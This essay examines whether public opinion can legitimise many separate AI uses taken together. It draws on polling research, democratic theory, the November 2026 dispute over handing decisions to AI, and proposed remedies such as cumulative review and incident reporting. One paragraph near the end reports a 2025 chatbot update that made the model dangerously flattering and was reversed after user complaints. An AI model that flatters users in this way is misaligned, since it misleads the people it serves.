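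Consent in a democracy doesn't require everyone's approval either. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes people accepting an outcome as fair when it isn't the one they wanted, which political scientists call "losers' consent." When there are many AI uses to decide on, nearly everyone loses on something. If six uses each have 70% support and people's views on them are unrelated, 88% of people oppose at least one. That seems acceptable if the procedure is fair and each person wins more often than she loses. It is harder to ask three of the five voters to accept the results, because they lose on two of the three proposals.

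### Should governments follow opinion at all?

How much it matters that the public has no overall verdict depends on what public opinion is supposed to do in a democracy. In *The Rational Public* (1992), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro gave it a large role. They accepted that individual answers are noisy, but argued that the noise cancels out across a population and leaves a collective opinion that governments ought to respect. Of more than 1,100 policy questions that pollsters had repeated in the same words, 58% showed no significant change in the answers.

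Suppose 20% of people firmly favor a use of AI, 10% firmly oppose it, and the other 70% pick a side at random. Polls will consistently show about 55% in favor, a majority that matches the balance of firm opinion. Opinion about AI in general also seems to have a steady direction. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys with different wordings and found more negative than positive views in every one. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, collected five polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The size of that majority depends a good deal on the question.

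But the noise cancels only if people err independently, and people who watch the same news don't. If a week of bad headlines lowers the share of coin-flippers who say yes from 50% to 40%, total support falls from 55% to 48%, and the majority disappears even though nobody with a firm view has changed their mind.

This position has another problem when applied to sets of AI uses. Page and Shapiro combined the opinions of many people, which is different from combining many uses of AI. On their view, someone should therefore ask the public about all the uses together, and the American polling firm Blue Rose Research recently came close to doing so. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that the firm surveyed about 2,000 American adults on the futures that AI companies describe as success. Of these adults, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, 65% opposed a world without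 work, and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people).

Teslo interprets this as a rejection of AI "gone right". The result is good evidence that people dislike that outcome but much weaker evidence about sets of ordinary uses, because someone can object to a world run by superintelligent AI and not mind twenty programs that sort tax returns. Blue Rose would have had to describe some of the stages between the two to find out where people start to object.

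William Riker thought no such verdict exists. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) he argued that the result of a vote depends on the procedure as well as on what people want, so it can't be called the will of the people. The five voters, for example, adopt all three uses if they vote on each separately and none if they vote on the three as a package. Riker would say that neither result is the true one. The critic's complaint would then fail, because a vote on the whole would have had no more authority than the votes on the parts. Riker valued elections because voters can use them to remove officials. Gerry Mackie replied in *Democracy Defended* (2003) that Riker's historical examples of majority cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are mistaken, and that such cycles are rare in practice.

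Even Riker's modest demand, that voters be able to remove officials, is hard to meet for AI. Voters can remove a mayor who bought too many cameras, but they can't vote out everyone responsible when a mayor, a federal agency and three companies share the decision.

In 1975 Christopher Achen blamed inconsistent answers on vague questions, but he later came to a darker view of voters. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), he and Larry Bartels argued that most people take their policy views from their party and social group, and that they punish governments for things no government controls. Their best-known example is a fall in support for President Woodrow Wilson in New Jersey beach towns after shark attacks in 1916. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall later examined other fatal shark attacks and found little sign of such an effect. But the two American parties switched positions on AI after 2024,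 which fits the book's account of party loyalty quite well.

If Achen and Bartels are right, the critic's argument fails at its first step, because a government can learn very little from majorities for single uses. The government's defence fails too, because an agency could no longer justify a system by citing its 61% support. Achen and Bartels's account doesn't imply that engineers or companies should decide instead, and they worried that powerful groups already get more than their share.

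### Answering for it afterwards

Lisa Disch argues, in a 2011 article and in *Making Constituencies* (2021), that representatives help create public opinions rather than simply passing on existing ones. They do this by telling people what an issue is about and who is on which side. On this view, nonattitudes before a campaign don't undermine democratic legitimacy, and the framing experiments show ordinary politics at work. Legitimacy depends on whether rivals can challenge the framing and voters can judge the result. The worry is that politicians who shape the opinions by which voters judge them could manipulate their way to approval. Disch responds by asking whether opposing voices have a real chance to be heard across the political system as a whole.

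The American midterm elections of November 2026 were a partial test. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that voters had signalled unhappiness about AI, and that Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January, seem to be taking this seriously. But a vote for a party is a vote on a package of issues, including AI, taxes, abortion and the president. Voters may also see no party worth rewarding. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which Americans had little confidence in either party to manage AI. Companies that adopt AI don't face elections, so on Disch's view their choices are legitimate only if elected politicians make them a political issue.

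James Fishkin would give weight only to the opinions people hold after deliberating, as they do in his polls. This deals with nonattitudes, and a panel could examine a whole set of AI uses in a weekend. Cristina Lafont objects in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that a panel can't authorise anything for everybody else. A random sample resembles the public at first, but the more its members learn, the less they resemble everyone else. The rest of the public then has to defer to people they didn't choose, can't remove and may well disagree with.

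The Norwegian deliberative poll partly supports this objection, because participants came to favor using AI in parole decisions while the control group stayed opposed. If Norway had treated the panel's final view as consent, it would have adopted a system that the rest of the country probably still opposed. Lafont still thinks such panels can be useful for starting a public debate by showing people where their opinions might change. A panel that approved six systems individually but rejected them together would be a very good way to start that debate.

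### The dispute of November 2026

A disagreement about handing decisions to AI became public on 25 November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an article for Axios, Mills (2026) reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that people should drive less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Similarly, they argue that once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to let it do so becomes irrational or even unethical.

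A government that adds up polls is reasoning from parts to a whole, and so is anyone who uses the safety records of individual AI systems to justify delegating most decisions to AI. Each delegation may be justified by its own safety record, but it doesn't follow that all of them together are justified, because a self-driving car's safety record contains no information about what happens when people have stopped making most decisions.

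Mills also listed areas where Amodei had spoken of humans stepping back. In February 2026 Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over", adding that society would need time to adapt. He has also said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

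Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), a Newsweek article, reports his complaint that the reporting had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a particular task from beginning to end. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called AI governing society "a terrible idea" and his view of AI completing tasks "mixed". His examples of tasks were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. He accepted that some uses might have to slow or stop, to give people time to adapt to lost jobs or to keep AI from building its successors with too little supervision. Axios stood by its report.

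Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, questions Amodei's statement that AI must answer to legitimate democratic processes. Lovely thinks any such process would begin by asking whether to build a technology meant to replace human labor. Companies instead ask people how they would adjust it, as when Anthropic and a nonprofit invited about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide Claude.

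Lovely is right that the choice of question can decide the answer. In the Blue Rose poll, 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing, which gives some support to his claim that no public would vote for the project. But few societies have voted on a technology before anyone built it, and cars and the internet got whatever legitimacy they have from laws passed afterwards. That precedent is less reassuring if there is less time to pass laws on AI.

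Altman's side also has a gap. OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, says the industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will take over running society. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he explains that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good. His point is important because people who believe they can't refuse aren't consenting, but his employer is building the same kind of systems. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published five days after the Axios report, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but such limits would still allow any number of weaker systems.

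### How many tasks would blur the line?

Amodei's distinction between kinds of delegation is clear for a single car but harder to apply when the tasks belong to the same institution. Suppose a claim at a welfare office passes through five officials, each of whom catches half of the unjust refusals that reach them. If their errors are independent, about 3% of unjust refusals (0.5⁵) get past all five. If the office then replaces the officials one at a time with software that has a shared blind spot, such as misreading foreign birth certificates, every unjust refusal of that kind will get through once all five are replaced.

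| Officials replaced by software | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unjust refusals of this kind that nobody catches | 3% | 6% | 13% | 25% | 50% | 100% |

A pollster who asked about replacing any one official, with the other four still in place, could truthfully say that the share would rise by 3 points. Adding up the five separate rises gives about 16 points, but replacing all five officials would raise the share by 97. Software might produce fewer unjust refusals to begin with, so the office as a whole could still improve. But applicants with foreign birth certificates would no longer have anyone who might notice that they had been unjustly refused.

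In this example, whether AI is assisting or governing depends mostly on whether anyone is left who could stop a decision. No particular number of tasks turns assistance into government. One official in the chain isn't enough if that person has to approve 480 decisions in an eight-hour day, or one a minute. It also matters whether the delegated tasks include writing the rules. An AI that drafts next year's benefit formula for a minister who always signs is closer to governing than any number of programs that apply the formula.

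One of Amodei's own examples, writing software, comes close to the line he draws, because the software can be the next AI system. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's codebase in September and speeds up the development of the next model. People at Anthropic presumably still decide what to build. But many ordinary programming tasks can add up to the situation in which Amodei wants limits, and he hasn't said how anyone would notice when that happens.

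The public's answers are no more precise. In the October poll, eight in ten Americans wanted AI kept under human control. Amodei, Altman and Wang could all claim to agree, and so could the welfare office when it had only one official left to sign forms.

### Remedies and what they cost

A review of cumulative effects would at least make someone consider the combined effect of AI systems. From 1978, American environmental rules required federal agencies to consider a project's effects together with those of other past, present and foreseeable projects, whoever ran them. An agency that wanted a new AI system could similarly have to list the systems that already judge the same people and describe what the new one adds. But full environmental statements took four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, and an AI system would be long out of date by then. Review requirements are also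 easy to abolish, and the White House withdrew the environmental rules in 2025. A review limited to systems that share data or affect the same people would be quicker, and would cover the cases where people's preferences about one system are most likely to depend on the others. The agency that wants the system would still make the decision.

Expiry dates force legislators to decide again. In 2023, France let the police use software that scans camera footage for events such as crowd surges, as an experiment due to end in March 2025. An official evaluation found uneven results, but Parliament voted to extend the experiment to 2027 anyway. The Constitutional Council struck out the extension only because it had too little to do with the transport bill that contained it. Renewal tends to become a habit, especially once an office has dismissed the people who used to do the work. If fifty systems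 expire on fifty different days, legislators will renew them one at a time, and the problem of judging each system separately from the whole will return. A common expiry date would avoid that by putting all the renewals to a single vote.

Congress already votes on a kind of package, the budget resolution. Before a 1974 law introduced it, Congress passed spending bills separately and had no regular vote on the total. The resolution sets the total before members settle the parts. Congress often fails to pass one, and the political scientists John Ferejohn and Keith Krehbiel showed in 1987 that fixing the total first doesn't necessarily produce a smaller budget. AI also lacks a common unit like the dollar. A legislature could cap something countable, such as the number of databases that police systems may combine, but any single measure would leave out a lot.

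Whoever assembles a package can also strongly influence the result. The Swiss pension experiment showed that compensation can win support for cuts that people reject when offered alone, which may be a fair compromise or a way to get an unpopular system through. Switzerland's constitution limits this power by requiring each popular initiative to cover only one subject. Applied strictly to AI, that rule would forbid the vote on the whole package that the critic wants.

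A less demanding approach is to give one body a vote on each new system and tell it which systems are already running. San Francisco did this in 2019, when it required its Board of Supervisors to approve city departments' surveillance technology. This resembles the sequential voting that Lacy and Niou studied. In 2024 the city's voters loosened the rule and let the police try new technology for up to a year before seeking approval. They may have regretted the delays, or cared more about crime that year. Either way, they could change the arrangement because a body they elect ran it. No such arrangement covers what private companies do.

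Panels could judge a whole set without waiting for a legislature. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposes a citizens' assembly for humanity, independent of AI companies and governments, to help set the pace of AI. The essay compares the AI race to a hunting party that can catch a stag only if nobody runs off after a hare. Companies and countries would all prefer a slower, safer race, but each fears that the others will break away. They need checks on one another and a witness they all believe, and evaluators hired by the companies can't fill that role for a rival government.

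Lafont's objection is stronger here than in Norway, because there is no world electorate to confirm or reject what the assembly decides. National panels can at least return the question to voters. In 2004 a citizens' assembly in British Columbia backed a new voting system by 146 votes to 7. In the referendum that followed, 57.7% of voters agreed, short of the 60% required, and in a second referendum in 2009 only 39% did. An AI panel that claimed to speak for the province could have been wrong by a similar margin.

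Fulay and colleagues note that assemblies also often hold only 100 to 200 people and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The researchers tested a cheaper way to get people to accept decisions they disagree with. In an experiment with 181 people recruited online, some explored a display of other participants' recorded experiences with issues such as the minimum wage. Everyone in the experiment faced decisions that went against their stated preferences, and those who used the display rated the process as more legitimate. This is encouraging, but the experiment measured how legitimate the process felt, and an agency could use the same display to get people to accept a decision it should have dropped.

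That leaves ways to withdraw consent after a system is running. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose that people affected by an AI system report bad experiences to an administrator, who looks for patterns and takes an agreed action when the reports meet a set condition. They base this on the American system for reporting vaccine side effects. They also point to April 2025, when users complained that an update had made ChatGPT dangerously flattering and OpenAI reversed it about a week later. OpenAI was free to ignore those complaints. The proposal would be stronger where a government or nonprofit runs the reporting and the AI system's operator has promised in advance to respond.

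Dai and colleagues tie every report to one system, because nobody would know what to fix from vague complaints about "AI". As a result, nobody collects reports about the combined effect of several systems. The woman four programs turned down would file four reports, and each administrator would see one ordinary refusal. An administrator could instead evaluate all the systems that screen people in one city together, but then the cause of a pattern would be harder to find, and the four companies would have to share records. People who never learn that software judged them wouldn't report anything.

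Withdrawing an AI system also requires an alternative to return to. A welfare office that wants to be able to switch off its software has to keep enough trained officials to process claims by hand, and pay them even in years when nobody uses that option. Few agencies will do that unless a law requires it, since they often bought the software to save on staff.
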